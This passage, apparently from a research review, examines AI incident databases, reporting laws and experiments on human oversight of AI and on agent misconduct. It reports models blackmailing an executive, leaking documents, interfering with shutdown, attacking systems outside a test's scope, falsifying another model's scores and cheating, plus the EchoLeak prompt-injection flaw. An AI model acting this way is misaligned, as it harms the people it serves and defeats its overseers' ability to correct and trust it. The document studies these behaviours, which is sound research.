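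Allowing several codes per incident helps only if the news reports mention several causes. When lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues coded both the hallucination and the lawyers' failure to check it, because the harm required both. But the totals for their four groups of causes add up to 540 for 499 incidents. If every incident received at least one code, no more than 41 of them, or 8%, had causes in more than one group. Joint causes may be that uncommon, but short news stories that give only one explanation would produce the same result.

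### Incidents that the news never covers

Journalists prefer surprising, controversial events that are easy to explain, and companies have little reason to publicise their internal failures. Suppose 1,000 harmful deepfakes and 1,000 accidents with companies' AI agents occur in a year. If journalists report 20% of the deepfakes and 2% of the accidents, a database that collects every story will contain 200 deepfakes and 20 accidents, so deepfakes will make up 91% of its entries even though the two are equally common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates. If California's claims about OpenAI are right, the company had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests.

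The people who submit reports add another bias. Richards and colleagues found that a few contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, while most had submitted only one. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time. The number of reports about an incident is therefore a poor measure of its importance. The databases also rely mainly on English-language sources.

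The databases do not record how often AI systems are used without incident. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in one category of incidents, but without the distance driven, that number cannot show whether the cars are dangerous. The lack of usage figures also makes trends hard to interpret. The number of incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected rose sharply from about 2020 and faster after 2022, but children's use of AI grew too. If incidents quadrupled while use grew tenfold, the risk per use would have fallen by 60%. More complete reporting could also raise the number of recorded incidents without any increase in harm.

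There is also no settled way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments should be counted once or many times. If every recurrence counts, the GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter hundreds of millions of users could outweigh everything else in the database, instead of counting as a single incident.

The databases also contain few near misses. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both accept them, but someone has to make them public first, and Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. If the wholesaler's manager had paused the agent in time, no newspaper would have written about it. The databases therefore contain many cases in which oversight failed or was absent and few in which it worked, so researchers could not use them to measure how often overseers succeed, even if every entry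 were coded perfectly.

Aviation collects such cases by making them safe to report. Wei and Heim explain that the US aviation regulator has NASA run its voluntary reporting system because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA can offer anonymity and some protection from liability to people who file reports. A similar system for AI could record cases in which people stopped an agent in time, provided companies trusted the organization running it.

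### The records that investigators need

Better information about each incident would solve part of the problem. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way of finding the causes when an agent does harm. They distinguish three kinds:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
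- *Contextual factors* are the conditions of a particular use, such as a vague task, excessive access to tools, or a web page containing hidden malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. In the wholesaler's case, the agent mistook live accounts for duplicates, which would count as an error of understanding. The broad login and the unclear instruction to "clear out" the duplicates would be contextual factors, and a training method that rewarded low duplicate counts would be a system factor. This scheme clearly improves on the one based on goals, methods and failures, because investigators can record both the login and the agent's error.

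Each kind of cause requires different evidence.

| Records | What they could show at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, with instructions, written reasoning, actions and times | Whether the agent missed the rule about approval or recognised it and went ahead |
| System documents and change logs | Whether the vendor had recently changed the model or its standing instructions |
| Information about tools, including permissions, errors and the state of the data | What the login allowed, how the agent obtained it and what it deleted |

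Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to show why public information is not enough to explain an incident. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft repaired it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. These two failures could need different remedies, and the model's written reasoning might help to show which one occurred.

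Because logs can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs and that companies keep the complete ones for investigators. Reports should also name the exact version of the system, so that investigators with secure access could try to reproduce the event. Logs may be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. If an agent slowly corrupted a database and nobody noticed for three months, the most useful evidence might be gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no logs kept.

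The framework covers the people around the agent in less detail. Ezell and colleagues draw on an aviation scheme with separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but their own three categories have no equivalent of either. An investigator who collected every record in the table would learn about the login but could still miss the manager's twelve jobs. A study of governance would need organisational records as much as the agent's logs. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve these records, including documented safeguards, oversight structures and the routes for approving or escalating decisions.

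### What new reporting duties would supply

Companies have most of these records but little incentive to publish them, so governments may have to require reports. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rules concern illegal content and users' complaints. The European and Californian rules, and those New York has adopted since, are closer to accident reporting.

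Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, which may delay many of these reports. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident.

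The European definition covers actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But California's definition counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, might therefore qualify only under the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute that.

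How regulators ask about causes will affect what they learn. The European Commission's template starts with open questions, such as "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive answer for a final report. The OECD's proposed form records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers. A form that lets companies report several causes, and say how certain they are of each, would avoid the worst fault of giving each incident a single code.

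Even good reports would leave gaps. The wholesaler's deletion would probably fall below every legal threshold for reporting, and confidential reports may never reach independent researchers. The forms that Sidhu and colleagues compare cover dates, systems, causes and harm. This information will help regulators explain individual incidents. But to know how much a login with broad access or an overworked manager raises the risk, they also need to find out how often firms use similar agents under similar conditions without trouble.

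## Experiments on people who supervise AI

Unlike incident databases, experiments can show how often overseers catch an AI system's mistakes, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how often people reject them. In several recent experiments, people who were free to overrule an AI system accepted a large share of its mistakes. People also overrule correct outputs.

### Two ways to supervise badly

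*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by *automation bias*, the habit of accepting automated output even when it is wrong. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as the wholesaler's manager would if she approved a list of live accounts headed "duplicates". In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failing, rejecting correct output, is called *algorithm aversion*.

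A supervisor who makes both kinds of mistake can do more harm than good. Suppose a share *e* of an agent's outputs are wrong, and she accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *r* of the correct ones. If rejecting a wrong output always corrects it, and rejecting a correct one always creates a mistake, she reduces the number of mistakes only when

*e*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*)*r*.

With *e* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.4, the manager corrects three of every 100 proposals. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her supervision does net harm once she rejects more than three of the 95 correct proposals, or about 3.2%. If a wrongful deletion costs the wholesaler ten times as much as a needless refusal, that limit rises to about 32%.

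This calculation helps to explain a well-known 2024 study by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials with doctors. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI on its own. Doctors can improve by following good advice even if they get no better at rejecting bad advice.

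*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how medical experts used AI support when estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts replaced their initial judgement with the AI's. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 38/560, or about 7%, but the experts could not have made this error in many of the 560 assessments, because it requires the AI to contradict a correct judgement. If that happened in only 100 assessments, for example, the experts gave way in 38% of them.

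### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The EU's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to protect people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers provide this protection in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

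One group chose without AI. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

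Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet the generic system changed whom they chose. If its advice raised the chance of choosing a man over a woman from 50% to 55%, then over 1,000 such choices, 50 jobs would go to men instead of women, even though the overseers often disagreed with the system.

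The professionals may also have noticed the discrimination and decided not to prevent it. The generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, which gave them a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that some of them lacked a motive to intervene, which is one of the conditions for control, more than they lacked information.

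### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve or refuse actions as well as judge advice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

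One group had to approve or refuse every action and approved 40% of the excessive ones. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. They approved 46% of the excessive ones. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

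The group that used standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

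Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, and users have the right to extend an agent's task. Excluding that call lowers the first group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. It is harder to explain why 12 people in the group let the agent read their private messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the original participants.

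In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by planting faults in a coding agent's work. Each of their 36 participants supervised the agent through six short programming tasks. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with recorded outcomes, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

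In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| Stage reached | Silent defects | Share of the previous stage |
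|---|---|---|
| Participant received the faulty code | 71 | |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. As in the hypothetical chain of noticing, understanding, acting in time and stopping the system, the losses at each stage compound. Choosing what to check was by far the weakest step. If everyone had checked a relevant risk and the later shares had stayed the same, participants would have fixed 65% of the defects through these stages instead of 37%.

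### How delegation changes what people ask for

Delegating may also make a principal behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain 25 cents by lying. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

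| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports, only one of them honest | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

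In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the method almost as it had in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues argue that examples and goals let people profit from a lie without having to state it. For example, someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine decided how to pursue it.

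The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. Some may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating. The fall from 95% to 75% is more convincing, because participants who wrote rules had to specify each false report. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall so far in that group.

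The researchers then compared machines with human agents. About a quarter of the 390 people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some cheating, but participants asked for no more from machines than from human agents. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying, while language models carried out about 95% of them in the dice game and about 60% in a game about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. In the tax game, however, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents.

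In these cases the models did what their principals wanted, so the harm did not come from a loss of control. But the principals no longer had an employee who might refuse. If a wholesaler's manager told a clerk to invent invoices, the clerk might object or report her, and expecting this might stop her from asking. A fully obedient agent would give her more control but remove that restraint.

An explicit ban on false reports, placed at the end of the principal's message, reduced the models' compliance most. General reminders about honesty reduced it much less in three of the four models tested. These were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may refuse more often. The first two experiments used simple algorithms instead, so their findings about people do not depend on how an AI model behaved.

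Delegation can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People may also prefer not to delegate. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, and 74% of those who had delegated by writing instructions said they would rather do it themselves in future.

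### What helps supervisors and what does not

Explanations of an AI system's output are a popular remedy for overreliance, but their results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which biased AI advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

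*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for explaining an agent's answers to web research tasks. It listed each task's requirements, put green check marks beside those the agent had rated as met, and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether answers were correct, both with this interface and with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers in 48, though the sample is too small to rule out a real gain. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The check marks may have reassured them about answers that were wrong.

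*Feedback* looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how they had done, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants got better at recognising what their checks revealed, though they did not check more often. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. One participant also began to suspect a trap, which would not happen in the same way at work. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report a less encouraging experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

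A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference could easily be smaller than it looks.

The evidence that more time helps people supervise AI is weaker than it seems. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, but they may have spent the extra minutes fixing the defect after finding it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave way to wrong advice, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

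None of these experiments randomly assigned people to training. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends training, guidelines for overriding AI, and data on each person's performance, but its experiment did not test any of these. Expertise in the work probably matters. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, although these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a course on using the tool might help less than a course on programming.

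*Incentives* are hard to separate from expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to review the AI's advice carefully. The experts knew more, but they may also have cared more. Pay alone did not stop professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from overruling the AI, even though they lost money by doing so.

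Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. It does not eliminate overreliance, since the tumour experts had made their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct judgements.

### How far the experiments apply, and the case for better design

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks. Developers who use agents also plan the work and try to prevent problems, which most experiments leave out. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes and had no real money or messages at risk. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. Professionals with a duty to the people affected might do better because the stakes are higher for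 them.

Other features of the experiments probably make supervision look better than it is. The coding agent made mistakes in four of every six tasks, and Yan's agent went too far in seven of 18 actions. A supervisor whose agent errs once in a thousand actions has much less reason to stay alert. Participants also knew researchers were observing them. Failure rates in a workplace may therefore be higher or lower than those in the experiments. Differences between groups that did the same tasks are more informative, particularly where the researchers assigned people at random.

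Supporters of human oversight reply that it fails when designers leave everything to a person's vigilance. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine criticise much current practice, but they also cite British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the agent's plan before it acts, asking them to confirm irreversible steps and letting them interrupt or take over. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes reserving certain stages of expert work for people, so that the process cannot continue without their judgement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that designers should measure how many errors people detect and how well they recover, since the presence of an approval button is little evidence that oversight works.

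These are mostly proposals, and there is reason to be cautious about them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface to help people find errors, and users appreciated it, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

The best experimental support for the reply comes from safeguards that do not require anyone to notice a problem. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Every attempt to read private data went beyond the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all of these attempts without interfering with the tasks, yet only 10 of 35 people chose one. The automatic checks in the coding experiment reported some defects to participants and prevented them from continuing until the code passed. These rules and checks work only for problems that somebody anticipated. The person who writes them has to decide what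 the agent may do before seeing the case, and most of Yan's participants avoided that decision by choosing "ask".

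## Experiments that change the model or its working conditions

Fixed rules and automatic checks protect a firm whichever model it uses, but how often an agent triggers them depends partly on the agent. Agents are easier to experiment on than supervisors because researchers can run one model thousands of times under conditions they choose.

Experimenters can change the conditions and keep the model, or change the model and keep the conditions, as in the proposed test on a copy of the wholesaler's database. The same runs can show that both matter and that they *interact*, meaning that the effect of a condition depends on the model. For example, a clearer instruction might end one agent's wrongful deletions at the wholesaler but have no effect on another's. Any estimate of how much clear instructions help would then have to specify the agent.

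### Different models in the same test

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave three OpenAI models the same simulated hacking test. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The simulation had no internet connection, and Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports. The summary probably encouraged Astra to look for another route, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this in ordinary work.

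Because the test was the same, the gap must come mainly from the models. Part of it may reflect differences in skill, since a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail.

AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the agent explicitly to the local systems it had listed, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering those requests could have refused them, but this would not have helped with the other two models, which never asked for permission.

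OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. The two rankings could both be right if Astra behaves better than Sol in most work but worse in a difficult hacking test without classifiers. But the tests counted different kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI sells the model it was assessing, so this is weaker evidence of an interaction between model and working conditions than a single experiment would be.

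AISI had seen similar behaviour outside a simulation two months earlier. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had again switched off the developers' classifiers. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. A human reviewer blocked the most serious attempt, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

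| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the ten runs had fallen at random among the 78 by Mythos 5 and Sol, the chance that nine or more were by Mythos 5 would have been less than 2%. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the challenge within its scope. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than Sol, the comparison is biased against it. The prompt does not fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

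The software developer Simon Willison thinks the setup explains a great deal, and finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The 44 uneventful runs by other models suggest that the setup is not the whole explanation, although some of those models may have lacked the skill. The limits were also only partly clear. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems outside it, but did not include rules for using the internet.

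Models that are similar on one kind of misconduct can differ on another. In other AISI hacking tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.5 tried to cheat almost as often as Sol (11.4% and 12.6% of runs) but completed none of the attacks in the September simulation, a difference that a customer comparing only cheating rates would have missed.

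### One model under different conditions

The best-known experiment on working conditions is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). It gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company, where each model could discover that an executive was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model later that day and whether the model had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. They counted how often each model tried to blackmail the executive, using 100 runs for each rate.

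The odds ratio in the following table measures the effect of the goal conflict. The odds of blackmail are the number of runs with blackmail divided by the number without it. For Claude Opus 4, the odds were 96/4 = 24 with both the goal conflict and the threat, and 86/14 = 6.1 with the threat alone, so the odds ratio is 24/6.1 = 3.9.

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither | Odds ratio for the goal conflict |
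|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 184 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | No finite value |

If the goal conflict had the same effect on every model, the ratios would be roughly equal. The ratio of 184 is based on a single case of blackmail, but the contrast between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 is too large to be chance. Model and conditions therefore interact strongly in this scenario, as they do in the invented two-by-two example. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, and Llama 4 Maverick didn't even when there were both.

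In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. Anthropic made clear that nobody would replace the model, so it had no need to protect itself. GPT-4.1 leaked in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 4%, although the two had blackmailed at fairly similar rates when both conditions were present. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, but in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

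Anthropic also tried forbidding the conduct. With both conditions present, direct prohibitions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but its leaking rate only from 96% to 75%. This is a large effect for three lines of text, but far too small for a firm that has no other safeguard to stop the agent from leaking its confidential documents.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived. Its researchers closed off honest alternatives, for example by suggesting that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind. They also placed the useful facts side by side, which may have prompted the models to use all of them. The versions without a goal conflict also gave the model no assigned goal, so Anthropic changed two things at once, which weakens the comparison in the table.

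### Self-protection or unclear instructions

Some models keep working after a warning that they will be shut down. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a set of simple problems and set up a shutdown mechanism that could stop them before they finished. According to its first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test, but three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered.

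These results could mean that a model was protecting itself, or that it was told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and gave the wrong instruction priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's setting. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that, judging by the model's written reasoning, it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the researchers told the model that accepting shutdown took priority, it no longer resisted.

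Palisade tried similar wording on other models, telling them that accepting shutdown came before "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. The rise is small and may mean little. It matters more that Grok 4's resistance didn't fall, because it is hard to see what was still unclear about the instruction. The DeepMind explanation therefore fits Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but not every model.

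Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Resistance varied substantially between models and depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. A firm would naturally put a stop rule in the system prompt, so it should test whether its agent obeys the rule there.

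One reply to *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objects that the dispute misses what is worrying about these cases. A model can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, like the hypothetical agent that disables its stop procedure to finish a job, and almost any goal could give it a similar reason to resist. This is a fair point about future systems, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. Resistance that disappears when the task loses priority is evidence that the model pursues its task too hard, not that it has a lasting drive to survive. Researchers could distinguish these explanations further by scheduling the shutdown for after the model has finished, when a model that cared only about the task would have no reason to interfere.

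The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* applies the unclear-instructions explanation to Anthropic's blackmail results. The explanation fits GPT-4.1, which never blackmailed without an assigned goal, but it fits Claude Opus 4 badly. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs where it had no assigned goal and faced replacement by a model that Anthropic described as having the same priorities. Self-protection is not the only possible explanation even in that setup, because some models doubted the description of the replacement and others reasoned that losing them would harm the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

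A 2026 experiment led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested models whose own survival was not at stake. When assessing another AI model, they sometimes falsified its scores to protect it, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The prompt did not mention protecting the other model, but the models had read documents about their relationship with it, which may have suggested doing so.

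### Twelve conditions at once

An AISI experiment from April 2026 repeats parts of Anthropic's study with newer models and better controls. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments, some adapted from Anthropic's, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They varied 12 conditions randomly and independently of one another, so unlike Anthropic, they could separate the effect of assigning a goal from the effect of a conflict over that goal.

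This design was also meant to avoid a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which the company threatens to replace the model, see no misconduct, and adjust other details until some appears. If misconduct then falls when they remove the threat, it might have fallen after almost any change, because they had adjusted everything else to work with the threat in place. Anthropic had adjusted its prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, so its comparisons may exaggerate the effect of removing the threat and the conflict. The AISI researchers also had to adjust their environments, since their first versions typically produced no misconduct, but they tried each adjustment on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models.

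Their statistical model treats the odds of misconduct as

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂),

where *b* is a baseline for each model and environment, and each *c* depends on the state of one condition. Each condition therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Assigning a goal multiplied them by roughly 1.5 on average, and so did a goal conflict. Together that makes about 2.3, much less than the ratios for most models in Anthropic's study. The conduct was also milder, such as failing to send an email that the user had asked for.

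Models misbehaved less when their instructions told them to consult people when uncertain, or to avoid doing things people would disapprove of. The researchers classed these instructions as "non-strategic" because they do not change what a model could gain by misbehaving. They classed six other conditions, including goal conflicts, threats and human review, as "strategic". Each group accounted for about half of the explained variation in behaviour. That split depends on which 12 conditions the researchers chose, so it does not measure how much misconduct comes from bad motives.

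A model that schemed to protect its goals should misbehave more when misconduct would work. Järviniemi and colleagues found only a small effect of this, and threats to the model had less consistent effects than goal conflicts did. They take both results as some evidence that the models respond more to the prominent features of a story than to consequences. However, the models may have overlooked the chance of success, because the researchers described it only briefly but described a goal conflict at length.

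The experiment also suggests that the same conditions affect models differently. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased misconduct by Anthropic's models, reduced it for Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, though the size of the effect varied widely. It was particularly large for the Claude 4.5 models in a test about buying computer chips. Faced with a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email. This was counted as misconduct, though many employers would consider it good judgement.

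AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* concludes that earlier cases of misconduct partly indicate genuine misalignment. The paper itself is more cautious, avoiding the term "misaligned behaviour" for its results and stating that they provide no direct evidence about how the models make decisions. This caution seems right, because the chip-buying test shows how a benign motive can produce the measured behaviour.

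### Models that recognise a test

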